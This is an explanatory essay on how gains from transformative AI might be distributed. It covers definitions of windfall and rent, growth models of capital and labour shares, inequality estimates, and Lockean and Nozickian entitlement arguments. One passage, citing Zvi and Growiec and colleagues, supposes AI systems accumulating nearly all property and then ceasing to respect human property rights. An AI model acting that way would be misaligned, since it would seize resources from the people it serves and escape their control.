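# Who should share in the gains from transformative AI and from lucky discoveries

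## What are the gains from AI, and when is a gain a windfall?

Advanced AI may produce more wealth than any earlier technology, and people disagree about who should have it. Philosophers and lawyers have long argued over whether someone who gets rich by luck, say by stumbling on a valuable drug, may keep all of it. AI makes this question more important because only a few companies build the most capable systems, and they could make very large profits.

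Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Karnofsky (2016) set out the term for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* and described three ways a system might qualify. It could do everything that human scientists do, and so develop the technology that drives such a change. It could do the work that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of its wages, at about the cost of employing people. Or it could be a technology such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, advanced enough to drive the change directly. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) noted that AI surveillance might permanently strengthen authoritarian governments against dissent, but still placed this far below the threshold for transformative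 AI.

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, define transformative AI more narrowly, as AI that lets machines, unaided, perform every economically valuable task better than humans, so that firms could automate all human labour. They wrote in September 2026 that no such transformation had yet occurred. The definition affects the argument about sharing because workers can no longer share in the gains through wages if AI can replace all labour, whereas a revolution in science or weaponry might leave most jobs in place.

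### The forms the gains take

The most visible gain is the profit of the AI companies, the firms that develop the most capable models. The gains of those who own compute, the chips and data centres on which AI runs, are almost as visible. These owners may collect rent, which in economics is income above the minimum needed to attract the work or investment. NVIDIA, the chip designer, reported net income of $65.3 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. Margins like that suggest rent but do not prove it, because one quarter's accounts cannot show what risks investors took in the years before the boom.

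Rent on compute may not last either. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) compares two versions of a model economy. In the first, compute is a fixed input that other inputs can partly replace, and the rent falls from 64.28 units to almost nothing. In the second, compute puts a hard ceiling on output, and the rent rises from 445.50 to 606.53. Whether chip owners keep earning high rents therefore depends on whether chips remain the bottleneck.

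Workers can gain through wages if AI makes their work more valuable and their employer passes the gain on. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) points out that an employer can instead expand, or cut staff and keep the surplus. Evidence that AI speeds up a task therefore does not show that anyone's pay will rise.

Users gain as well. Consumer surplus is the difference between what users would have paid and what they did pay. A person who would pay $30 a month for a chatbot and gets it for $20 has a surplus of $10 a month. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) measured this surplus by asking 1,908 American users in March 2026 whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in return for a sum drawn at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. It estimated that the average user would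 want $124.50. For 115 million users, that comes to about $172 billion a year, up from $116 billion in July 2025. Nguyen's running tracker, also called *What is generative AI worth?*, put the figure at $183 billion for July 2026.

These sums need some care because the offers were hypothetical. Half of the users would have given up the tools for about $11, so a minority holds most of the surplus. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the $172 billion with consumer revenue of $14.2 billion and concluded that users capture most of the benefit. But the revenue figure is a forecast for 2025 and leaves out business customers, so the true gap is probably smaller. Growiec and colleagues suggest that the industry is charging little for now to grow quickly. If it later raises prices, part of the users' surplus will become company profit, even if AI is no more or less useful than before.

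New knowledge and power over other people do not immediately show up in anyone's income. Anyone can use a discovery once it is public, unless a patent or secrecy prevents it, but one side's gain in power is usually another's loss. A government or company that controls decisive surveillance or weapons has power that cash payments cannot divide, and it may also be able to refuse every other claim.

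### Three meanings of "windfall"

The word "windfall" goes back to medieval England, where commoners could not fell trees for fuel but could keep wood blown down by storms. In the strict sense, a windfall is still a gain that comes largely from factors outside the recipient's control. Some writers also use the word for a gain larger than was needed to motivate the effort, though "rent" is a clearer word for that. Others use it for any enormous profit.

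In *Pandemic Windfalls and Obligations of Justice*, the philosopher Berkey stays close to the strict sense, defining a windfall as a sizeable gain that does not result from careful or strategic planning. A large inheritance counts even if the heir has expected it for decades. Berkey then narrows the term to the part of the gain that leaves a person with more than justice allows. Someone who had nothing, ought to have had $100,000 and wins $500,000 in a lottery has a windfall of $400,000. This definition excludes gains that only bring people up to what they ought to have. But it also builds a view about justice into the word, which makes it awkward to use when asking whether luck by itself weakens a claim.

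In *Of Equal Wrongs and Half Rights* (2007), the legal scholars Parchomovsky, Siegelman and Thel instead define a windfall as a gain or loss that would not have been worth any effort to promote, prevent or allocate in advance. When two parties go to court over such a gain, the scholars argue for splitting it equally, because neither a reward nor a penalty would have changed how a sensible person acted.

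Rent is the return on an investment above what the money could have earned elsewhere. Hebous (2023), in *Has the Time Come for Excess Profit Taxes?*, defines excess profit as profit above that opportunity cost, and treats windfall profit, the lucky gain from unforeseen events, as one part of it. If investors could earn 8% elsewhere and a safe project pays them 30%, the rent is 22 percentage points.

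Risk makes it harder to calculate how much of a gain is rent. Suppose ten companies raise $100 million each, nine of them lose everything, and nobody could have known in advance which one would succeed. For investors to earn 8% on the whole billion, the survivor has to return $1.08 billion. Once the outcome is known (ex post), the survivor's backers have made nearly eleven times their money, and almost all of it looks like rent. But none of it is rent when judged before the outcome is known (ex ante), because investors would not have funded the ten companies for less. Much of the disagreement over large technology fortunes is about whether to judge them ex post or ex ante.

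*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any extremely large profits. It defines these profits by their size, regardless of luck, as profits that a firm could not earn without economically transformative breakthroughs in AI. Its worked example is a firm that earns $5 trillion in a year.

A lottery prize is the clearest case of a windfall in the strict sense, because the winner chose to buy a ticket but had no control over the draw. It is less clear whether the prize is also rent, because people buy tickets in the hope of a jackpot. *Taxing windfall money* (2026) offers some evidence from Portugal and Spain, which both began to tax lottery winnings in 2013. Across 348 EuroMillions draws, the tax cut sales by 11.75% when the jackpot was low and had no significant effect when it was high. It seems that the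 state can tax part of a large jackpot without putting buyers off, which makes that part rent or something close to it, although even a large jackpot is far smaller than $5 trillion.

An oil firm's profit after a price jump is a more mixed case. The IMF's *Taxing Windfall Profits in the Energy Sector* (2022) describes the profits that followed that year's surge in fossil fuel prices as windfalls, and no single producer controlled the surge. The extra money was not needed to get the wells drilled, because they already existed. A defender of the firm can answer that oil companies drill expecting a few very good years to make up for the bad ones, in which case some of the boom profit is part of the ordinary return. In October 2022, European Union countries avoided that argument with a rule of thumb. They counted as windfall the part of a fossil fuel firm's taxable profit that was more than 20%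 above its 2018–21 average. A firm that had averaged €10 billion and then made €30 billion would have a windfall of €18 billion. This is easy to calculate, but it only measures the change from past profits, so it would treat high rents as normal if a firm had always earned them.

Suppose an AI company plans for a decade to earn trillions and then does. By Berkey's standard of planning, the profit is hard to call a windfall, at least if it arrives by the planned route. Berkey leans towards counting gains from plans that pay off in unplanned ways as windfalls, so a company that meant to sell office software but grew rich from a drug its model found might still have one. If the standard is control, the answer depends largely on how much of the success came from things the company did not do, such as other people's published research or a fall in chip prices. Whether the profit is rent does not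 depend on planning. If the founders and investors would have done exactly the same for 1% of the payoff, taking the odds of failure into account, the other 99% is rent.

### Four grounds for a share

Calling a gain a windfall does not settle who should have it. People defend claims to a share on several grounds, and these can support opposite conclusions.

Desert is a claim based on what a person did or contributed. Entitlement is a claim based on having acquired something by a rightful procedure, whether or not the person deserves it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on desert, entitlement depends on social or legal rules, while a person can deserve something where no rules exist. Julian Sanchez, a writer on politics, gives two examples. A passer-by who makes a heroic effort to stop a purse snatcher may deserve a reward without being entitled to any particular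 sum. A lottery winner does not deserve the prize, having done nothing that the losers did not do, but is entitled to it because the organisers promised it to whoever held the winning ticket.

Distributive justice concerns how a whole society's wealth ought to be spread. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice* surveys the main principles, including strict equality. The philosopher John Rawls's difference principle allows inequality so long as it leaves the worst-off materially better off than strict equality would. Luck egalitarians try to separate the results of people's choices from the results of their luck. Berkey divides views of distributive justice in a different way. On some views, a distribution is just when the outcome meets a standard, such as everyone having enough for a flourishing life. On others, including that of the libertarian Robert Nozick, it is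 just when the right procedures have produced it. On Nozick's view, justice requires only that people be entitled to what they have, not that the distribution fit any further pattern.

Efficiency concerns the size of the total gain and gives nobody a personal claim to a share. The efficiency case for taxing rent, according to Hebous, is that a well-designed permanent tax does not change investment decisions, because the project would be worth doing without the rent. A temporary tax does change them. An economist can therefore want to tax the oil firm without believing that it did anything wrong or that anyone else earned the money. Similarly, someone who thinks an AI founder deserves very little may still oppose a heavy tax for fear that it would stop the next founder from trying.

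So people who agree on one ground can still disagree about who should get the money. Two people may both think a lottery winner does not deserve the prize, but one thinks the organisers' promise is enough to entitle the winner to it, while the other thinks the poverty of the winner's neighbours outweighs that promise.

### The claimants and the two questions

Founders and staff can appeal to desert, because they did the work, and to entitlement, because their contracts and shares give them a legal right to the proceeds. Investors rely more on entitlement, and on the efficiency argument that nobody will fund risky ventures without a chance of profit. The people who wrote the training data, the text and code from which models learn, say that they contributed too. However, *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (2026) presents a model in which compensating them raises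 the price of their own work and lowers consumer surplus. Taxpayers can point to the public money that supports universities and basic research.

Displaced workers may claim a share because of what they lost rather than what they contributed. Citizens in general may claim one as members of the society whose laws and markets make the profits possible, or because distributive justice requires it. People abroad have the weakest legal standing but may have a great deal at stake. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) relays a warning by the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz that AI may undo the strategy of poor countries that develop by offering cheap labour. These groups overlap. A programmer in Nairobi may have written code that a model was trained on, then lost work to that model, and may also use it every day for free.

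Every dispute about these gains involves deciding who has a claim and which institution could honour it. These questions need separate answers because there may be no institution able to honour a good claim. A national tax office can collect from companies within its reach and pay its own citizens, but it isn't responsible for the programmer in Nairobi. Companies could voluntarily pledge to share gains across borders, but the pledge would bind only those that signed. Sometimes there is also too little money. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models an economy with a single AI monopolist and finds that, early in the technology's spread, the monopolist's rents are smaller than the losses of the workers AI replaces. At that stage, even if everyone agreed that those workers had the best claim, a tax on the monopolist's profits could not compensate them in full. The government would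 also have to tax the workers whose pay AI had raised.

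## Who receives the gains if policy does not change?

Without new policy, most of the gains will probably go to whoever owns what remains scarce, because buyers pay the most for what they cannot easily get more of. If people remain scarce, AI can raise wages. If AI can replace people but still needs chips and robots, the owners of that hardware gain the most. Growiec and colleagues set out both possibilities in one simple model.

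### What stays scarce

In the model, an economy needs physical capital and cognitive work. Physical capital means machines and buildings, including the chips and robots that AI uses. Cognitive work means the instructions that direct the machines, and these can come from people or from AI software. In symbols:

Y = [αK^θ + (1 − α)S^θ]^(1/θ)

S = [βH^ω + (1 − β)A^ω]^(1/ω)

Y is output, K is physical capital and S is total cognitive work. H is the part of that work that people do, and A is the part that AI does. The weights α and β, both between 0 and 1, set how much capital counts relative to cognitive work and how much people count relative to AI.

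The exponents θ and ω show how easily one input can replace another. Growiec and colleagues assume θ is negative, so capital and cognitive work are both needed, and adding more of one without the other helps less and less. Similarly, ω is negative when people and AI are both needed. It lies between 0 and 1 once AI can do every essential task, and at exactly 1, AI can replace people at a fixed rate until nobody is left working.

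If each input earns roughly what it contributes, capital's share of income is α(K/Y)^θ. Because θ is negative, that share rises when capital is scarce relative to output. People's share of the payment for cognitive work is β(H/S)^ω. As AI grows, H becomes a smaller part of S, which raises people's share if ω is negative and lowers it if ω is positive.

If AI remains a tool, human work is the bottleneck. AI software becomes so plentiful that its share of income falls towards zero, and workers and owners of capital divide the rest.

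When AI can do some essential tasks alone but not others, workers move into the tasks that still need them. AI adds far more to output than it would as a tool, but the human tasks limit production and their price keeps rising, which economists call Baumol's cost disease. The share going to AI software may stay high for longer in this case, but it still eventually falls towards zero.

When AI can do all essential tasks, physical capital replaces human work as the bottleneck. Physical capital's share of income then approaches 100%, while the shares of workers and AI software approach zero.

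The table uses invented numbers to show how this happens. Both weights are one half and θ is −1. The exponent ω is −1 when AI is a tool and 1 when it can replace people entirely. In the tool case, capital only doubles, because there would be nobody to direct more machines.

| | At the start | AI as a tool | AI replaces people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human work (H) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AI work (A) | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
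| Physical capital (K) | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Output (Y) | 1 | 2.0 | 19.6 |
| Capital's share of income | 50% | 50% | 98% |
| Workers' share | 25% | 50% | 0.002% |
| AI software's share | 25% | 0.05% | 2% |

Workers' total pay is their share of output multiplied by total output. It roughly quadruples when AI is a tool. When AI replaces people, it falls by more than 99%, even though the economy becomes almost twenty times as large.

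The owners of the software that transformed the economy end up with little because software can spread almost instantly to all existing hardware, whereas somebody has to build each extra chip or robot. Once there is more than enough software, another copy adds almost nothing, but another chip to run it on adds a great deal.

This result depends on software growing faster than hardware. If capital in the last column grew about 500-fold, as much as cognitive work, it would receive only half of the income. AI software would receive nearly all of the other half, and workers would earn the same as they did at the start. Elsewhere in the paper, Growiec and colleagues assume that capital and cognitive work grow at the same rate in the long run, which is hard to reconcile with a capital share of 100%. They also leave out market power. A company with the only AI model good enough for some task could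 charge far more than the cost of running another copy.

The transition could also favour the AI companies. Growiec and colleagues expect that software's share may rise sharply before hardware becomes the bottleneck, especially if AI can operate much of the existing machinery. Since a handful of firms own the best models, inequality could exceed its long-run level in those years.

Countries that import their AI also lose part of the income to owners abroad. This can make a country look more equal, because less income remains at home to be divided unequally. Growiec and colleagues note that, for residents, it makes no difference whether the money goes to foreigners or to autonomous AI systems.

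Because the model treats human cognitive work as one input, it cannot show which workers gain. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* separates workers into three groups and assumes that people build the AI. The wages of those who build it, such as machine learning engineers, rise faster than the economy grows. Pay grows in line with the economy for doctors, teachers and others whom AI helps but does not replace. Customer service staff, translators and others who compete with AI earn less than before, because AI keeps getting cheaper.

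In that model, the ratio between the builders' wages and the replaced workers' wages depends only on how productive AI is, so having more engineers and fewer translators would not narrow the wage gap. A monopoly in AI would narrow it, because the monopolist would charge more and so slow the spread of AI, but there would also be less to share. This model is probably a better guide to the years in which AI still needs people to build it, and the Growiec model to the years after that.

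### Who owns the capital

If almost all income goes to the owners of capital, income becomes about as unequal as the ownership of capital. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, by the economist Trammell and the podcast host Patel, supplies the Gini coefficients that Growiec and colleagues use. This measure of inequality is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and above 0.9 for shares in public companies.

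The Gini coefficient for share ownership has to be inferred, because nobody seems to have estimated it directly. In 2023 the wealthiest 1% of American households owned 54% of public shares, the next 9% owned 39%, and the bottom half owned 1%. If ownership were equal within each group, the coefficient would be 0.9. It is probably higher, since holdings within the top 1% are also very unequal.

If everyone held the same mix of assets, a rise in capital's share of income to 100% would raise the Gini coefficient for income from 0.42 to about 0.75. Trammell and Patel expect more inequality than this because the poorer half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in housing, and cheap houses are of no use for building or running robots. The most valuable assets may be young private companies, which ordinary savers usually cannot invest in. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth.

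Trammell and Patel then ask whether the gap would keep growing. The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that wealth becomes more concentrated over generations because the rich save more and earn better returns. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so when the rich accumulated more capital, their returns fell and wages rose. But if robots can use the extra hammers, accumulating capital no longer limits inequality in this way.

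Trammell and Patel suggest that the Gini coefficient for income might settle at around 0.95 after full automation if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. But they doubt that it would settle at all, because the rich tend to save more and have access to better investments, such as private firms, whose share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19% now. Whoever was richest at the time of the transition could therefore keep getting richer relative to everyone else, which is why Trammell and Patel favour a steeply progressive tax on capital.

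### Would capital really take everything?

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that capital's share may rise but disputes that it will reach 100%. For labour's share to fall to zero, either people must have no comparative advantage in any task, or capital must keep growing faster than labour forever. The second condition holds only if new machines keep earning enough to justify building them, however many already exist.

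Rapid progress makes it harder for capital to keep accumulating, because last year's machines become obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value a year and savers want a 3% return for waiting, new machines have to earn 33% a year. If the return falls below that, the stock of capital stops growing and workers keep some share of income. Albrecht thinks capital's share could level off at 60% or 70%.

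Trammell and Patel expect returns in a fully automated economy to be many times 5%, so a return of 33% might be possible. Nobody has data on such an economy, and the disagreement is about how high returns would be and for how long. Even if Albrecht is right, a capital share of 70% would cut labour's share to about half its usual level. The objection is stronger against the claim that workers end up with nothing than against the claim that owning capital will matter much more.

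Workers can also keep a share if customers want a human to do part of the work. In an interview with Patel, the economist Alex Imas of Google DeepMind called this the relational sector. For example, a patient might pay more to hear a diagnosis from a doctor even if AI did all the other work. In an experiment Imas helped run, people bid real money for an art print. They bid much more for a one-off print by a person than for one by AI, but their bids for the human print fell sharply when there were 500 copies. The number of copies did not affect their bids for the AI print.

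The experiment suggests that people value a connection with the maker, but it cannot show how much of their income they would spend on it. In the same interview, Trammell imagined a Mongolian centuries ago considering a similar question. The Mongolian might have predicted that once horses, yurts and yogurt were plentiful, people would spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, machines brought a huge variety of new things to buy, and singers' share of spending stayed tiny. Trammell expects the same to happen again but admits it could go either way.

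In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi accepts that the conclusion follows from Trammell and Patel's assumptions but disputes them. Trammell and Patel assume that people will keep owning the capital and that property rights will survive, even for someone who claims to own a galaxy. If AI systems can own property, Zvi expects them to invest better than people and end up with nearly all of it. Growiec and colleagues describe a similar scenario, in which AI systems run their own growing economy and the human share of the total shrinks towards zero. If those systems then stop respecting human property, schemes for sharing wealth among people no longer matter.

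Zvi also questions whether inequality would be so bad in a world this rich, since a person with a long, healthy life and plenty of money may not care that somebody else has vastly more. Zvi's main reservation is that great wealth can turn into political power. That is a strong reason to care about relative as well as absolute wealth, because the people with political power also decide whether anyone without capital receives an income.

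### How much users keep

Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that users already get most of the benefit from AI, which suggests that the gains may not go mainly to the owners of capital. This fits an older finding about innovation in general. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators keep only about 2% of the value of their innovations.

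Using data on American non-farm businesses from 1948 to 2001, Nordhaus estimated that innovators receive about 2% of the gains from a new method over its whole life. In his estimate, their share starts at about 7% and falls by about a fifth each year as rivals catch up. If a new method saves $100 a year, the innovator makes about $7 from it in the first year, $5.60 in the second and less than $1 by the tenth, while the saving continues.

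The figure may not apply to AI, because it is an average across a whole economy and most of the innovations behind it did not cost billions of dollars to copy. Growiec and colleagues think that high training costs push AI towards natural monopoly, which would let the leading companies keep more of the gains for longer. But if rivals can match each new model within months, profits could fade faster than Nordhaus found. Even 2% of a $10 trillion annual gain would be $200 billion a year.

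Nordhaus's estimate is also compatible with the owners of capital receiving almost everything, because innovators are a different group. Trammell and Patel cite Nordhaus for the view that most of the profit from a new technology goes to the owners of whatever is used alongside it. Railways, for instance, mostly enriched people who had goods to transport. For AI, those owners would include the firms with chips and data centres. The Growiec model likewise leaves the owners of AI software with little.

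The users in Nordhaus's data also had wages to spend. Cheap AI services are worth much less to someone who has lost their income and still has to pay rent. So users could receive most of the value of AI today and still end up worse off later, if AI replaces the work that pays for everything else they buy.

### The picture in 2026

So far, AI companies have spent more of their revenue than they have kept. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had revenue of $16.95 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 1,127% in a year, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). It made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, attributes the change to $5 billion of short-term computing capacity.

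Anthropic has also committed to spend $895.4 billion on compute, about thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. These accounts and NVIDIA's large profits could reflect an early version of the Growiec endpoint, with hardware earning more than software, or a temporary boom in which chip production has not yet caught up with demand.

Investors could also lose heavily. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) cites projections of more than $1 trillion in AI-related investment worldwide in 2026. It compares the boom with the canal and railway manias of the nineteenth century, when overinvestment ended in a crash. After such a crash, users might keep a cheap and useful technology that investors had paid for.

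For now, rising share prices mostly benefit people who were already wealthy. Eight large technology companies with significant AI activities make up more than 40% of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and the wealthiest tenth of households own 93% of public shares.

The evidence from labour's share of income is less clear. Workers have historically received about 60% of national income. Trammell and Patel note that capital's share in American non-farm businesses has recently reached as much as 44%, which leaves 56% for labour, but that capital's share of the whole economy is lower and has changed less. Imas pointed out to Patel that accounting methods have changed over the decades, and that one study using constant methods found no fall in labour's share.

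The Congressional Research Service found no evidence of widespread labour market disruption from AI as of July 2026. That does not rule out a slow decline in some occupations. Imas gave the example of American telephone operators. Machines took from 1920 to 1940 to replace them, even though the technology already existed, and many of the operators found other jobs at lower pay.

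## Are AI companies entitled to what their systems earn?

The owners of chips and models may receive most of the income from AI, but that does not give them a right to it. The usual argument for such a right has four steps. An AI company builds its system out of things it bought or that anyone could use. Whoever makes something new in this way owns it, as long as nobody else ends up worse off. Owners may sell what they own on any terms that buyers accept. The proceeds therefore belong to the company, and a government that taxes them heavily is taking the company's property.

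A separate argument is based on desert. On this view, AI companies earn a lot because their work adds a lot to output, and people deserve what their work adds.

### Owning what you work on

The English philosopher Locke, in the *Second Treatise* of 1689, tried to explain how anyone could own part of a world that God had given to everybody in common. Locke argued that people own themselves and therefore their labour. Someone who gathers acorns under an oak mixes labour with them and so comes to own them. The gatherer doesn't need everyone's consent, because people would starve while waiting for it.

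Locke set two limits on what people may take. They must leave "enough, and as good" for others, as someone who drinks from a river does. They may also take only what they can use before it spoils, although money makes this limit easy to avoid because it does not rot.

Locke also thought that private property could leave other people better off. If ten enclosed acres produce as much as a hundred acres of common land, someone who encloses ten and lives off them has in effect given ninety acres to mankind. He estimated that labour accounts for at least 90% of the value of the things people use, and often 99%.

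This argument seems to suit software even better than land, because a company that trains a model with a published algorithm leaves the algorithm intact for everyone else. In *Lucky IP*, Goold and Simon (2022) set out the usual version for intellectual property, in which a person who mixes intellectual labour with an unowned idea owns the original result. They also defend it against the objection that many creators owe their success to luck. An AI company can also claim what its staff make, since Locke counted turf cut by a servant as the master's property.

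But the company's critics can also use Locke's account of labour. Locke pointed out that a loaf of bread contains the work of the ploughman and the baker, and also of the people who trained the oxen, mined the iron and built the ships. The list for an AI model would include chip designers, power engineers, academics who published their methods and, more contentiously, the people who wrote the training data. If labour creates ownership, it is unclear why the last people to work on the product should own all of it.

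In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, the libertarian philosopher Nozick (1974) found a deeper problem. Someone who pours a can of their tomato juice into the sea has mixed something they own with something they don't, but they have lost the juice rather than gained the sea. If labour creates ownership because it makes things more valuable, Nozick asked, why should the worker own the whole object and not just the added value? He thought nobody had yet devised a workable system of property in added value.

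### Nozick's researcher

On Nozick's theory, people are entitled to what they justly acquired from unowned things, and to what they received in a just transfer from someone entitled to it. An AI company that bought its chips, paid its staff and sold subscriptions to willing customers may therefore keep the proceeds, however unequal the result. This is also a reply to the point about the loaf of bread, because most of the people on the list sold their work for an agreed price.

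Nozick kept a weak version of Locke's "enough, and as good" condition, usually called the Lockean proviso. Under his version, taking something out of common use must not leave others worse off than if they could still use it freely. But people cannot complain merely because there is less left for them to claim, or because the new owner competes with them. A translator who loses work to an AI model would therefore have no complaint under the proviso.

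Nozick's example is a medical researcher who makes a new drug from chemicals that anyone can easily get. The researcher will sell the drug only on certain terms, which some patients may be unable to meet. Nozick thought this violated nobody's rights, since the patients can still buy the same chemicals and have lost nothing they would otherwise have had.

An AI company resembles the researcher in some ways, but its ingredients are harder to get. When it buys a large part of the world's supply of advanced chips, other buyers pay more or go without. Nozick would probably not object, because chips are manufactured goods that their makers chose to sell. The proviso also restricts purchases, but only those that leave people below a very low baseline, roughly how they would live if nobody could turn common resources into private property. He expected that a free market would never leave people that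 badly off.

Nozick makes an exception for catastrophe. If every water hole in a desert dries up except one, its owner may not charge whatever they like, even though they did not cause the drought. AI could conceivably create a similar case if automated firms bought up so much land and energy that people without capital could no longer feed themselves. Nozick's theory would then limit what those firms could do with their property.

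Nozick also considered someone who finds a natural substance in a remote place, discovers that it cures a disease and takes the whole supply. At first this harms nobody, because nobody else would have found it. Over time, it becomes more likely that someone else would have, so the finder's right might weaken. Nozick applied the same reasoning to patents. He concluded that anyone who independently comes up with a patented invention should be free to use and sell it, and that a patent should last about as long as it would have taken someone else to make the invention without knowing about the first.

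Libertarians disagree about what rights inventors should have. According to Reason's *The Patent Question*, the novelist Ayn Rand wanted only the first inventor to receive a patent, for a fixed term, while the economist Murray Rothbard wanted every independent inventor to have a weaker but permanent right.

Nozick's limit applies to the right to exclude others, not to profit itself. If rivals are free to build and sell models as good as an AI company's, the company already respects the limit, and Nozick would let it keep whatever customers still choose to pay.

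### Would somebody else have made it?

Lemley (2011), in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, argues that two or more teams working independently produce almost every significant invention at about the same time. Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone on the same day as Alexander Graham Bell. Joseph Swan sued Thomas Edison over the light bulb in England and won. Lemley cites a 1922 study by William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas that documents 148 simultaneous inventions. He also cites evidence that 90% to 98% of modern patent lawsuits are against independent inventors rather than copiers.

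In *A Critique of Mark Lemley's "The Myth of the Sole Inventor"* (2011), Howells and Katznelson argue that Lemley has the facts wrong about Edison, the Wright brothers, James Watt and others. Lemley rejected the criticism in *Lemley Responds* (2011). Even if all of Lemley's examples are correct, a list of simultaneous inventions cannot show how common such inventions are.

Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* cites a 1966 survey of scientists and modern records of protein structures, in which the chance that another team would independently make the same discovery was only about 2% to 3%. Brian Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* examines about 190 historically important inventions from 1800 to 1970 and finds much higher rates. More than one person had described or attempted a version that could plausibly have worked for 105 of the inventions, and more than one had succeeded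 or nearly succeeded for 72 (38%).

Lemley's "almost all" is therefore too strong, but the two sets of figures are compatible. Clancy found that more scientists compete to make a discovery when they can see in advance that it will matter. Everybody in the industry can see that a more capable AI model will matter, and several rich companies are trying to build one with similar methods. If the leading company had never existed, another would probably have reached the same capability before long.

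### What six months are worth

Suppose a company builds an AI system that is worth $1 trillion a year to the world, and something better replaces it after 20 years. Ignoring interest, the system is worth $20 trillion in total. Suppose also that a rival would have built the same system six months later. Without the first company, the world would have had 19.5 years of benefits instead of 20. The first company's contribution is the difference, $0.5 trillion, or 2.5% of the total.

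The answer changes a great deal if the rival is less certain to finish. The 2.5% and 10% annual chances in the table come from Clancy, who uses 10% to illustrate an important discovery. The calculations assume that the chance stays the same every year and that any rival finishes at the end of a year.

| If the first company had not existed | Average delay within the 20 years | First company's contribution |
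|---|---|---|
| A rival arrives six months later | 0.5 years | 2.5% |
| A 10% chance each year that a rival arrives | 8.8 years | 44% |
| A 2.5% chance each year that a rival arrives | 15.9 years | 79% |
| Nobody else ever builds it | 20 years | 100% |

A company in a close race can claim credit for only a small part of the technology's value, while someone who finds something nobody else was looking for can claim credit for most of the discovery's value. The economist Israel Kirzner went further and argued that discoverers in effect create what they find.

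The benefits may also grow over time. If they rise steadily from nothing to $2 trillion a year, the total is still $20 trillion, but arriving six months earlier adds about $1 trillion, because the extra half-year comes at the end, when the system is most useful. That is still only 5% of the total. But six months can matter enormously to particular people, such as patients who would otherwise die waiting for a drug.

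A small contribution does not necessarily mean that the company is overpaid. If it kept 2%, the share Nordhaus found for innovators in general, it would receive $0.4 trillion, slightly less than it added by arriving early. If it kept 10%, it would receive $2 trillion, four times what it added.

### How long real leads last

The gap between closed and open-weight models gives a rough idea of how far ahead the leading AI companies are, though nobody can observe what would have happened without the leader. Companies sell access to closed models without releasing them, while anyone can download an open-weight model. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the best open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026 the gap was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo, the best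 American open-weight model. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average gap of four months in data from the first part of 2026.

These figures make six months look realistic, but the true lead could be longer because, as Raschka notes, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released. The measured lead also depends on the test. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot access.

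A single company's lead could also be shorter, because its closest rival may be another company's closed model. In October, Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had the same score on one widely used index.

The biggest difficulty is that the followers have seen what the leaders did. A company that catches up in three months may have learned from its rival's published research, or simply from seeing that it was possible. Potter tried to exclude such cases from the count of inventions. Thomas Hancock, for example, developed a process for vulcanising rubber only after studying a sample of Charles Goodyear's. So the measured gap shows how quickly others can follow, and independent discovery could take much longer. But Lemley suggests that inventors may work faster because they fear losing a race. If so, the followers deserve some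 credit for the leader's speed.

A short lead can still be profitable. The newsletter Interconnects observes that many users keep paying for the most capable model, but the cost of a task falls steeply once an open model can do it. This competition helps limit how long a company can profit from being first, which is part of what Nozick wanted a time limit on patents to do.

### Deserving what you add

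The desert argument often relies on a result from economics. In a competitive market, an employer keeps hiring until another worker would add no more to revenue than they cost. Each worker therefore earns their marginal product, the amount by which output would fall if one worker like them left. The same applies to machines. The American economist John Bates Clark argued in 1899 that such a market gives everyone what they create.

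However, a person's marginal product depends heavily on what other people do. In the Growiec model, workers' pay soars if AI remains a tool and collapses if AI replaces them, although they do the same work in both cases. A defender can reply that desert depends on how much one's work is worth to others, not on effort. But this has the strange implication that workers come to deserve almost nothing because somebody else built robots.

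Dividing up what people produce together is also hard. Suppose a team of engineers and a data centre make $100 million together and nothing apart. Each adds the full $100 million, so if each deserves what it adds, they deserve $200 million between them. The race between two AI companies has the opposite problem. The world would lose $0.5 trillion without the leader and nothing without the follower, so neither company can claim the remaining $19.5 trillion.

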